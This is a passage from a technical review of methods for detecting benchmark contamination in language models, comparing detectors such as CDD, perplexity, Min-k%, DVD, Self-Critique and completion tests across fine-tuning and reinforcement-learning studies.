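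These are the accuracies for the 410-million-parameter model on GSM8K after three passes through the training data, where guessing would give 0.50:

| Fine-tuning | Copies of leaked set | CDD | Perplexity | Min-k% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
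| LoRA, rank 256 | 5 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full | 5 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a single copy, CDD scored between 0.50 and 0.53 on all three datasets. It reached 0.92 or more only on GSM8K, and only with ten copies and enough trainable capacity or training time. The largest model was trained for three passes in 27 contaminated conditions across the three datasets. Accuracy exceeded 0.55 in seven of these conditions for CDD, 26 for perplexity and 25 for Min-k%. Changing the temperature, the number of samples or the edit limit didn't make CDD work where it had failed.

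Sela's explanation is that training can teach a model something from leaked questions without causing output collapse, in which the model gives nearly the same output despite random sampling. In one leaked problem, Martha has 18 crayons, loses half and buys 20 more, so she ends up with 29. After rank-8 training on ten copies of this problem, the model answered 42 with greedy decoding and 38 in a sample. It had learned the layout of GSM8K solutions but couldn't recall this one. After full fine-tuning, both outputs reproduced the leaked solution, including its answer of 29.

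The training loss explains why perplexity works in the first case and CDD doesn't. Loss is the average of −ln p over the training tokens, so when rank-8 training reduced it from 2.35 to 1.26, the typical token probability rose from about 0.10 to 0.28. This threefold increase is easy to see in the text's perplexity, but a 100-token answer almost never repeats when each token has a probability of 0.28. CDD's accuracy rose only in runs where the loss fell below about 0.5, and some runs with low loss still showed no collapse.

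Even where CDD worked, the collapse was only partial. After full fine-tuning on ten copies, the average peakedness of leaked GSM8K questions was 0.34, meaning only about a third of the samples were near-copies. CDD could still detect the leaked questions because the clean ones had a peakedness of zero.

### How far the results carry to other models

Sela warns against applying these findings to larger models without further tests. Larger models generally memorize more easily, so CDD should need fewer exposures to work on them. The two studies also count exposures differently. Dong and colleagues count each pass through the leaked data, whereas Sela counts copies, and the model saw each copy three times. CDD's failure at one copy therefore came after three exposures, and ten copies amounted to thirty.

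To reconcile the results with Dong and colleagues', Sela argues that the absolute number of trainable parameters matters most. Rank-8 LoRA trains about 4 million parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model but only 98,000 in the smallest Pythia model. The number of trainable parameters can't be the whole explanation, though. On GSM8K with ten copies, full fine-tuning of the 160-million-parameter model trained 162 million parameters and CDD was still at chance, while rank-256 LoRA on the 410-million-parameter model trained only 25 million and reached 0.92. On MATH, the same LoRA setting reached 0.83, while full fine-tuning of the same model stayed at 0.51. The size of the original model and the type of problem clearly matter too, and Sela says the reasons for the differences between datasets aren't fully understood.

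CDD can fail on larger models too. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) planted questions with worked solutions in the training data of four reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. CDD's average AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.56.

All of these experiments planted the questions during fine-tuning, when a model sees a small dataset several times. Accidental contamination is more likely in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, where a test question may appear only once. Fu and colleagues tested whether a related measure, the entropy of a model's next-token predictions, could distinguish texts the model had seen from texts it hadn't. For pretraining data from Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53 in the results they highlight. For fine-tuning data, it was 0.93 on one medical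 dataset but about 0.55 on another and 0.54 on a set of chat conversations.

Perplexity and Min-k% were also near chance on the pretraining data, so Sela's near-perfect results for them may not carry over either. Fu and colleagues also found that when seen and unseen texts came from different subject areas, perplexity mostly reflected which area had more predictable text. An evaluator who compares an old benchmark with a newly written one could therefore mistake a difference in style for contamination.

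*Hubble* reports that planting one copy of each test item in the pretraining data was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks in models trained on 100 billion tokens. Detectors separated planted items from others more easily as the number of copies increased. Test items can therefore inflate a benchmark score even when they appear too few times to be detected easily.

### Training on altered questions

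Liang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to make their variants of test questions from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level math problems, and SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the variants but not the original questions.

Some variants are more than rewordings. One original problem has five real numbers that add up to 8 and whose squares add up to 16, and asks for the largest possible value of one of them, which is 3.2. The variant changes the totals to 10 and 20, which forces all five numbers to be 2. A model that recited the variant's answer would get the original wrong, but remembering the method could still help it. This kind of contamination is harder to distinguish from ordinary learning than a leaked answer.

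Their detector, DVD (Detection via Variance of generation Distribution), draws 50 answers and scores each by its 20 least probable tokens, as described earlier. It flags a question if the score varies unusually much across samples. These are the AUROC ranges for the Qwen models, with full fine-tuning and LoRA combined:

| Detector | Omni-MATH | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|
| CDD | 0.49–0.51 | 0.50–0.60 |
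| Perplexity | 0.54–0.57 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Min-k% | 0.51–0.58 | 0.34–0.54 |
| DVD | 0.67–0.77 | 0.67–0.77 |

CDD looks for low variability in the text of the answers, while DVD looks for high variability in how confidently the model produced them. A model trained on several variants might remember the steps of a solution without settling on particular names or numbers. Suppose 20 of its 50 answers follow those steps confidently but each differ from the greedy output in six places, and the other 30 are hesitant attempts at a fresh solution. None of the 50 is a near-copy under a five-edit limit, so CDD's peakedness is zero, but the gap in confidence between the two groups makes DVD's variance high.

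If the model instead recited one fixed text nearly every time, peakedness would be high and variance low. Both can be high if it recites the text only some of the time, as the earlier calculations for partial recall show. So a low value of either measure alone doesn't rule out contamination.

Liang and colleagues support their explanation by plotting the scores of sampled answers. The scores for contaminated questions had two peaks, one for confident answers and one for hesitant answers, while the scores for clean questions had only one. Two peaks among the answers to a single question would be the most convincing evidence, since combining easy and hard questions could also produce two peaks.

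Perplexity and Min-k% scored low on SuperGPQA. Perplexity's AUROC was as low as 0.37, which means it tended to rank clean questions as more familiar than contaminated ones. The two groups of questions may therefore have differed in some other way, such as difficulty or style, and any such difference might have helped DVD as much as it hurt perplexity. Running every detector on the same questions before the contaminated training would show how much of each result comes from the questions themselves.

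Answer length can also cause errors, since a clean model may switch between short and long solutions. If the 20 log probabilities add up to −40, DVD's score is −0.2 for a 200-token answer and −0.1 for a 400-token answer. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to length and answer format, and recommend calibrating it separately for each kind of task.

### Which methods need token probabilities

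The choice of detector often depends on what the evaluator can get from the model:

| Method | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| CDD | The text of sampled answers |
| TED | The text of sampled answers and a way to grade them |
| Perplexity, Min-k% | The probability of each token in the test question or its reference answer |
| DVD | Sampled answers and the probability of each token in them |
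| Hou and colleagues' correction | Probabilities at every step and control over which token comes next |

Perplexity and Min-k% take less computation than CDD because they need no sampling, and they were also more sensitive in Sela's experiments. With an open model, there is little reason to rely on CDD alone. But many commercial services return only text, which rules out every detector in the table except CDD. Dong and colleagues designed CDD for this limitation and then applied it to ChatGPT.

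## Contamination in models trained by reinforcement learning

The experiments described so far contaminated models by giving them solutions to imitate. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on questions and learns from the scores of its answers. Test questions can leak into this stage too, but the signs of contamination are different.

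### Learning from checked answers

Imitation training raises the probability of each token in a text the model is given. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes the answers itself and a program checks them, for instance by comparing the final number with an answer key. Verma (2026) writes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that imitation teaches form and RLVR teaches judgment.

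GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm for RLVR, repeats four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Give each answer a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Adjust the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

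Suppose a model answers the pen question eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If the eight answers were all right or all wrong, every advantage would be zero. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such questions give the model little to learn from.

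In reinforcement learning, contamination means that a test question was among the training questions and the checker had its answer. The model never trains on the reference solution, so it has no fixed text to memorize, and there is no reason to expect the perplexity of that solution to fall.

*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu et al., 2026) compared imitation and reinforcement learning on the same model, Qwen2-7B. The researchers planted 64 competition math problems in the training data and held out 64 others. After two passes of imitation, the loss on the reference solutions distinguished planted problems from held-out ones with an AUROC of 0.91. After a matching amount of reinforcement learning, the AUROC was 0.49, the same as before training. Reinforcement learning made the reference solutions less probable, but by the same amount for both groups.

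The leak did seem to affect accuracy, which rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the planted problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the held-out ones. The gap grew from about 1 point to 8, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 16. More than half of the increase came from the decline on held-out problems.

### Why answers narrow on unseen questions too

The reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, so it doesn't encourage a model to keep several correct methods. In the simplest form of this training, the average push on a method's raw score is the share of answers that use it, multiplied by its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model uses method A in 50% of its answers and method B in 20%, both always work, and the other 30% of answers are wrong. The average reward is 0.7, so the push is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for A and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for B. A's score rises faster because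 A was already more common, even though B is just as good.

Researchers call the loss of randomness during reinforcement learning entropy collapse, or policy collapse (a model's "policy" is how it chooses its outputs). *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a sharp fall in entropy early in training as a common problem. Verma saw this at step 30 while training a model to use a search engine. Training on human preferences also makes a model's writing less varied.

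The narrowing extends to unseen questions because a model uses the same parameters for every question, so habits that earn rewards on one carry over to others. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They sampled answers at several points during training and counted three-word fragments of mathematical reasoning that recurred in at least half of the answers to a question:

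| Training step | Recurring fragments, seen questions | Recurring fragments, unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 856 | 840 |
| 100 | 2,240 | 1,684 |
| 150 | 3,817 | 2,639 |
| 200 | 4,673 | 3,476 |

The count rose more than fivefold for seen questions and fourfold for unseen ones, so most of the narrowing occurred whether or not the model had practiced on the question. Variety also declined under DAPO, a variant of GRPO designed to encourage exploration. Repetition across samples is therefore normal for a reasoning model. Evidence of contamination has to come from extra narrowing on particular questions, and a fixed cut-off taken from models trained by imitation could flag many clean questions.

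### Asking for a different solution

Tao and colleagues concluded that low entropy alone was an unreliable sign of contamination. Their method, Self-Critique, tests whether the model can depart from its first answer:

1. Put the question to the model at temperature zero and record the entropy of its next-token probabilities at each step.
2. Show the model the question again with its first answer, note that the answer may or may not be correct, and ask for a different line of reasoning or an alternative solution. Record the entropies of the new answer, also at temperature zero.
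3. Compare the two sequences of entropies. A high similarity suggests contamination.

If E1 and E2 are the two sequences, the score is

score = cos(E1, E2) × (shorter length / longer length)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two sequences with the same pattern and 0 for two that never have positive entropy at the same position. The shorter sequence is padded with zeros. Suppose the first answer has entropies of 0, 1.0, 0 and 0.5. A second answer with entropies of 0, 0.9, 0, 0.6 and 0 has positive entropy at the same positions and scores 0.79. A second answer with 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0.6 and 0 scores 0.35.

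The position-by-position comparison can miss identical reasoning when the words shift position. If the model repeated its first answer with one predictable word added at the front, the entropies would be 0, 0, 1.0, 0 and 0.5. The peaks would no longer line up, and the score would drop to zero.

CDD counts near-copies among random samples to measure how stable a model's answers are when nothing prompts the model to change them. Self-Critique uses a second prompt to push the model to change its answer, then measures how much the answer stays the same. It uses no random sampling, so it doesn't measure variability across samples. It also isn't a rewording test, because the second prompt asks for something different.

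When Tao and colleagues left the first answer out of the prompt and only asked for an unconventional approach, detection fell to near chance. But even without contamination, a model that is shown its first answer might stay close to it because the problem has only one sensible solution, because the model follows instructions poorly, or because it tends to copy text from its prompt.

Self-Critique needs two answers per question, compared with 51 for CDD, but it also needs token probabilities. The probabilities of the few most likely tokens are enough. On one test, using the top three instead of the top 50 lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.70.

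### Results on planted questions

To test the method, Tao and colleagues built a benchmark called RL-MIA (Reinforcement Learning Membership Inference Attack). Membership inference means working out whether an example was in the training data. They added half the questions from two years of AIME, an American math competition, to a training set of about 46,000 problems. They also used two kinds of computer-generated logic puzzle. In Knights and Knaves puzzles, each person either always tells the truth or always lies. In SAT puzzles, the solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions.

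| Model | Detector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Knights and Knaves | SAT | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-Critique | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CDD | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Self-Critique | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | CDD | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each AIME test has only 30 questions, 15 of them planted. If a detector is guessing, the standard error of its AUC with m planted and n clean questions is

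√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

With 15 planted and 15 clean questions, the score of a detector no better than chance has a standard deviation of 0.107, so it would fall between 0.29 and 0.71 in about 95% of such tests. Self-Critique's two results of 0.72 are barely outside that range, and its AIME results on DeepSeek-Math are inside it. The puzzle tests each have 50 planted and 50 clean questions, so the range is narrower, from 0.39 to 0.61. All four puzzle results are above this range, which makes them better evidence. For SAT, Tao and colleagues calculate 95% intervals of 0.56 to 0.76 for Qwen and 0.55 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-Math.

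Even if the AUC of 0.70 is accurate, the method might reveal a difference between two large groups of questions but provides little evidence about any single question.

### Later tests

Zhang and colleagues trained the same two models on the same kinds of puzzle and retested Self-Critique alongside their own detector, Min-kNN Distance, which goes back to using random samples. It draws 32 answers and measures the distance from each one to its nearest neighbor among the others, counted in edits relative to length. The score is the average of the ten smallest distances, and a low score suggests contamination.

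| Model and puzzle | Self-Critique, Tao and colleagues | Self-Critique, Zhang and colleagues | Min-kNN Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Knights and Knaves | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAT | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, Knights and Knaves | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, SAT | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

Self-Critique did worse in all four cases, and its average fell from 0.66 to 0.50. The training runs differed, so the method may work only after certain amounts or kinds of training. Either way, the original results don't yet justify relying on it.

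Min-kNN Distance can detect contamination that CDD misses because it doesn't need near-copies of the greedy output. Zhang and colleagues found that answers to seen questions usually fell into two to four groups with similar reasoning. If the answers within each group differ in 30% of their tokens, none is within CDD's 5% limit, so CDD doesn't flag the question. But the nearest-neighbor distance of 0.3 may still be well below the distance for an unseen question.

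Across these four models and four publicly released ones, Min-kNN Distance averaged 0.70, compared with 0.51 for Self-Critique and 0.47 for CDD. The results for the released models are less reliable. Their seen questions came from each model's training set, while the unseen ones came mostly from competitions and difficult benchmarks. Perplexity averaged 0.67 on the released models but 0.53 on the puzzle-trained ones, so the seen and unseen questions for the released models probably differed in ways unrelated to training.

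For one released model, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the seen questions, and the AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. They infer that the narrowing isn't tied to exact wording. However, a difference in difficulty between the two sources would also remain after paraphrasing.

### What the model already knew

Liu and colleagues detect contamination by comparing a model with a copy saved before reinforcement learning. They sample answers from both versions and measure the differences in accuracy and token probabilities. A small classifier, trained on questions known to be in or out of the training set, combines these measurements. On Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.84, compared with 0.51 to 0.65 for detectors based on entropy. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the method identified 7% to 15% of the training questions.

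Its success depended heavily on how well the model did before and after training:

| Type of question | AUC across four trained models |
|---|---|
| Both versions always right | 0.49–0.55 |
| Both versions always wrong | 0.53–0.69 |
| All others | 0.77–0.94 |

The way GRPO calculates advantage explains most of this pattern, since the advantage is zero for any question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Failing to detect leaked questions that the model already knew matters less to an evaluator, because a leak can't raise a score that is already perfect.

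Tao and colleagues found something similar on GSM8K, which probably appeared in many models' pretraining data. They added half of the test questions to the reinforcement learning data of a small Qwen model. Self-Critique's AUC was 0.59 on the whole test, but 0.88 on the 10% of questions whose perplexity showed the weakest signs of earlier exposure. On random subsets of the same size, it was 0.54. If a model already gives a stable answer to a question before reinforcement learning, a stable answer afterwards is only weak evidence that the question was in the reinforcement learning data.

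### Looking at internal representations

Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, look inside the model instead of at its answers. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which represents the text as a list of numbers. LaRA (Layer-wise Representation Analysis) uses another model to write similar versions of a question, replace key information with blanks and paraphrase the result. It then takes three measurements at every layer:

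- how far the representation moves when the information disappears, compared with similar questions
- whether it moves in the same direction as the representations of those questions
- how much it varies across paraphrases of the blanked question

The final score averages these measurements after scaling them against questions known to be clean. LaRA therefore needs a set of clean questions and access to the model's internal states, so it cannot be used on models available only through a commercial service.

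Gwak and colleagues tested it on three released models, using 30 questions from each model's training data and 30 from AIME 2026:

| Detector | Eurus | LIMR | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaRA | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| CDD | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

With 60 questions, a detector that guessed at random would usually score between 0.35 and 0.65. Only one of LaRA's three results, the one on LIMR, is outside that range, while perplexity is outside it on both Eurus and LIMR. The training questions were also easier than the AIME questions. Before any reinforcement learning, the base model behind Eurus solved 27% of the training questions within five attempts, but only 3% of the AIME questions.

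A fairer comparison used planted and clean puzzles from the same source. LaRA scored 0.78 to 0.82 on LIMR and 0.62 to 0.72 on Eurus, so difficulty can't account for the whole result. But low variability contributed little. On LIMR, variation across paraphrases alone gave AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.60, while the other two measurements gave 0.66 to 0.76.

Dai and colleagues also tested how well a simple predictor could read the next token of the reference solution from the model's internal representations. Imitation training improved the predictions more for planted problems than for held-out ones, but reinforcement learning changed them almost equally for both. LaRA may be detecting something other than knowledge of the solution, or its signal may depend on the model.

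### When a model learns from both kinds of training

Many reasoning models first learn to imitate worked solutions and then go through reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues measured how well ten contamination detectors worked before and after the second stage. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on clean data and on solutions to half the questions from six benchmarks, then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning on clean questions.

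The loss on the model's own answers distinguished seen from unseen questions with an average AUROC of 0.75 before reinforcement learning and 0.61 after it. LiRA, which compares the model with a reference model and assumes access to similar training data, fell from 0.89 to 0.80. CDD was already near chance and went from 0.56 to 0.55. Reinforcement learning made the model more confident on both groups of questions, and the difference between them shrank.

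The contaminated model's benchmark scores stayed inflated after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, it averaged 8.8 points more than a model with clean fine-tuning. Afterwards, it averaged 7.1 points more than that same model, and 5.0 points more than a clean model given the same reinforcement learning.

Leaks during reinforcement learning itself had less effect in these fairly short runs. A Qwen model with clean fine-tuning averaged 39.7% when its reinforcement learning questions included the benchmark questions and 40.5% when they didn't. Wang and colleagues found no significant score inflation from these leaks.

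Detection was also poor when imitation training on contaminated data was the last stage, as in the four reasoning models on which CDD had scored only 0.50 to 0.56. The leak raised their average benchmark scores by 3 to 12 points, yet LiRA's AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.66. The models became more confident on both leaked and unseen questions from the same benchmarks, and repeated samples of their long solutions rarely gave the same text. It is hard to tell whether a gain comes from learning how to solve a type of problem or from having seen the questions.

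A detector score near 0.5 on a reasoning model is poor evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers release copies of a model from intermediate stages of training, so that outsiders can test it before later stages weaken the evidence of contamination.

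## Repeated sampling of models whose training data is unknown

When a model's training data is secret, evidence of contamination has to come from comparisons, such as between an old test and a new one. Those comparisons are informative only if the two tests are otherwise similar.

### ChatGPT and HumanEval

Dong and colleagues applied CDD to two versions of ChatGPT, dated June and November 2023. Both are far behind current models, so the study matters mainly as an early attempt to detect contamination from sampled text alone.

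The researchers made CDD stricter than in their experiments with planted questions. It counted only exact copies of the greedy output, and it flagged a problem only if copies made up more than 20% of the samples. With 50 samples, that means at least 11 copies instead of one.

The researchers compared three sets of programming problems: HumanEval, a rewritten HumanEval, and 90 problems from the easiest level of the competition site CodeForces. For the rewritten HumanEval, they changed the line that names each function and its inputs, translated the descriptions into German, French and Chinese, and showed the model different example tests. The CodeForces problems were all published since May 2023, and the researchers say ChatGPT's training data ended in April 2023.

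| Problems | Version | Solved | Average peakedness | Flagged by CDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | June | 61.3% | 0.131 | 23.8% |
| HumanEval | November | 72.5% | 0.233 | 41.5% |
| Rewritten HumanEval | June | 43.0% | 0.046 | 9.8% |
| Rewritten HumanEval | November | 46.8% | 0.059 | 11.0% |
| CodeForces | June | 6.2% | 0.005 | 0% |
| CodeForces | November | 7.9% | 0.006 | 0% |

Dong and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had probably trained on HumanEval problems and that the contamination was getting worse over time.

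The CodeForces comparison gives this conclusion little support, because the new problems were also much harder for ChatGPT. A model that can't solve a problem may write a different wrong program each time, while an easy problem may have one obvious short solution. If the greedy output is a 20-token program and each token has probability 0.95, 36% of samples will reproduce it exactly, well above the 20% cut-off. A 100-token program would need an average token probability above 0.98 to exceed the cut-off. A better control would have been new problems that ChatGPT solved about as often as HumanEval's.

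The rewritten HumanEval is a closer match because the underlying tasks are the same. In the November version, the number of flagged problems fell from 68 to 18 out of 164, which is hard to attribute to task difficulty. But a translated description and an unfamiliar function name could make a model less certain even on a task it had never seen, and the success rate also fell by 26 points. Rewriting some new problems in the same way would have shown how much of the drop came from the rewriting.

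The increase between versions is also ambiguous. Average peakedness rose by 77% on HumanEval, but also by about 30% on each of the other two sets. The CodeForces values are so small that their change could be due to chance. Still, the November version's answers may have become somewhat more uniform in general, as often happens with further training. The larger increase on HumanEval could come from more exposure to its problems or from more practice on short Python exercises like them.

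### Problems known to be in the training data

A few developers publish their training data, so researchers can test detectors on contamination that nobody planted. *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks* (Mathis, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Wien, introduces MathCONTA, a set of 100 math problems built for this purpose. Half of them appear word for word, with solutions, in OpenWebMath, a public collection of math web pages. Mathis took the other 50 from printed German textbooks and recent online posts, or wrote them himself. The two halves match in type and difficulty, and both range from school word problems to AIME problems.

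Mathis tested four open models that had trained on OpenWebMath. He tuned each detector's settings on 70 of the problems and measured its accuracy on the other 30, where guessing would give 0.50. He also compared how many problems from each half the models could solve:

| Model | CDD accuracy | Min-k% accuracy | Seen problems solved | New problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 0.43 | 0.63 | 36% | 30% |
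| Llemma 7B | 0.50 | 0.63 | 22% | 10% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.50 | 0.47 | 12% | 6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.43 | 0.53 | 42% | 36% |
| All four together | 0.48 | 0.56 | 28% | 20% |

No detector was significantly better than guessing, and a majority vote among six of them didn't help. On Llemma and OLMo 7B, the samples differed so much from the greedy output that peakedness was zero for both seen and new problems. CDD therefore put every problem in the same class, which gives an accuracy of exactly 0.50.

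With only 30 test problems per model, the study could easily have missed a weak signal. The 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 0.43 is 0.27 to 0.63. For the four models together, CDD's interval is 0.39 to 0.58, well below the accuracy of 0.71 that Dong and colleagues reported for planted math problems. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats four models' answers to the same 30 problems as 120 separate cases. Even so, CDD clearly did much worse here than on planted questions.

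The models solved more of the seen problems in all four cases, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The advantage was limited to the easier problems. On AIME and forum problems, the models' accuracy was 1% or less, even though they had trained on complete solutions to half of them. As in Sela's experiments, training on a solution didn't ensure that a model could reproduce it. Some of the contest problems appear several times in OpenWebMath, and Mathis didn't test whether repetition made those problems easier to detect.

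### Varied answers as evidence of clean data

Some researchers cite varied answers as evidence that models did not memorize a benchmark. This evidence is weak if contaminated questions usually produce varied answers too. Suppose 90% of contaminated questions and 99% of clean ones produce varied answers. An evaluator who initially thought a question was 50% likely to be contaminated should lower that estimate only to 48% after seeing varied answers.

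The evidence is weaker still if it measures variety across models instead of across samples from one model. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that large models did worse than small ones on 7.7% of benchmark problems, and checked whether memorization could explain this. Depending on the benchmark, 89% to 100% of the responses to a problem were distinct, which Hakim takes as evidence against memorization. But the responses came from 31 models, each giving one greedy answer per problem, so the figure doesn't show how much any one model varies across samples. If one model recited a memorized solution and the other 30 wrote their own, all 31 responses would still be distinct.

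Hakim's second check has the same problem. The standard deviation of response length was at least 31% of the mean on every benchmark, while Hakim expected less than 15% from memorized templates. But some models write more than others, which also raises the standard deviation. On the problems where large models did worse, their responses averaged 202 tokens, compared with 127 for small models. If half of the responses were exactly 202 tokens long and the other half exactly 127, the standard deviation would already be 23% of the mean.

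Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models know US population statistics, such as how marijuana use varies with age. To check for memorization, they compared each model's scores across tasks with the entropy of its probabilities over the answer options. They expected memorized questions to have low entropy and high scores, which would produce a negative correlation. They report no positive correlation for Llama 3 8B and Phi-4, and treat this as a lack of evidence for memorization. But that result is also consistent with a strong negative correlation, which is what they expected memorization to produce.

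Elsewhere, Plečko and colleagues state that they found no relation between entropy and score, which would be more relevant. Even so, a few memorized tasks could go unnoticed among the 169 in the benchmark. A model could also have learned the statistics without seeing the questions. Models did best on four of the ten datasets, and the exact figures for three of those are available on government websites.

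Comparing a model's output with the original text is a more direct check. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) removed one to three sentences from stories, news articles and Wikipedia entries and had 20 models fill the gaps. Only 1,624 of 1,279,880 responses, or 0.13%, closely matched the missing text. This supports their fairly narrow conclusion that reciting the originals wasn't a main reason for the models' scores.

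The low average match rate doesn't show that the texts were new to the models. Wikipedia is a common source of training data, so the models had probably seen many of the entries and couldn't or didn't recite them. A low average can also hide a few thoroughly memorized passages. Each gap received 140 responses, so about a dozen passages recited every time would account for all the matches. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that membership inference would give stronger guarantees.

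### Completing a question from its first part

A model that has never seen a test question might answer it correctly, but it would usually struggle to complete the question from its first half. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to investigate other researchers' finding that reinforcement learning raised the math scores of Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random or wrong, while Llama models gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 had already seen the problems in MATH-500, a widely used test.

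Researchers gave each model the first 80%, 60% or 40% of a problem as plain text, let it continue with greedy decoding, and checked whether the continuation exactly matched the rest of the problem. For example, given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?", which is how the original problem ends, and then gave the correct answer of 7.

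As a control, they used a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which contains 100 problems newer than the Qwen2.5 models. They also tested two years of AIME, with 30 problems each. These are the shares of problems completed exactly:

| Model | Test | First 80% given | First 60% given | First 40% given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
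| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

Wu and colleagues also counted how often the continuation contained the correct final answer. Given only 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen answered 2% correctly.

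This is much stronger evidence than the ChatGPT case because it compares two models on two tests. Qwen might have done worse on LiveMathBench because the newer problems are worded less predictably, but that wouldn't explain why Llama did so badly on MATH-500. Llama might be worse at predicting mathematical text in general, but then Qwen should have beaten it on LiveMathBench, where they tied. With no matches among 100 problems, Qwen's true completion rate on such problems could still be as high as about 3%, far below 54.6%.

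Wu and colleagues tested the effect of the rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new arithmetic problems they generated. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, but random or wrong rewards produced no reliable gain. This fits their explanation that the earlier gains depended on memorized problems. However, long arithmetic expressions differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways besides being new, so the experiment is weaker evidence of contamination than the completion test.

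Completion tests can also produce false alarms. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) measured how often seven models completed problems they couldn't have seen. With 80% of each problem given, exact matching flagged 8.6% of recent AIME problems, including 6.2% of those from AIME 2026, which is newer than all the models. A model can sometimes predict the end of a problem from its beginning or from the competition's usual phrasing. For instance, many AIME problems end by asking for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator.

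The completion rate therefore depends heavily on the number of missing words. A model with a 75% chance of guessing each next word of a 30-word problem would complete the last six words 18% of the time, the last 12 words 3% of the time and the last 18 words 0.6% of the time. Llama's results on MATH-500 fall about as steeply, so they may involve no memorization. Qwen's results fall much more slowly. If its 65.8% for the shortest endings came from guessing each word with the same probability, it should have completed only about 28% of the longest ones, but it completed 39.2%. Some of that difference could arise because certain problems are easier to guess than others.

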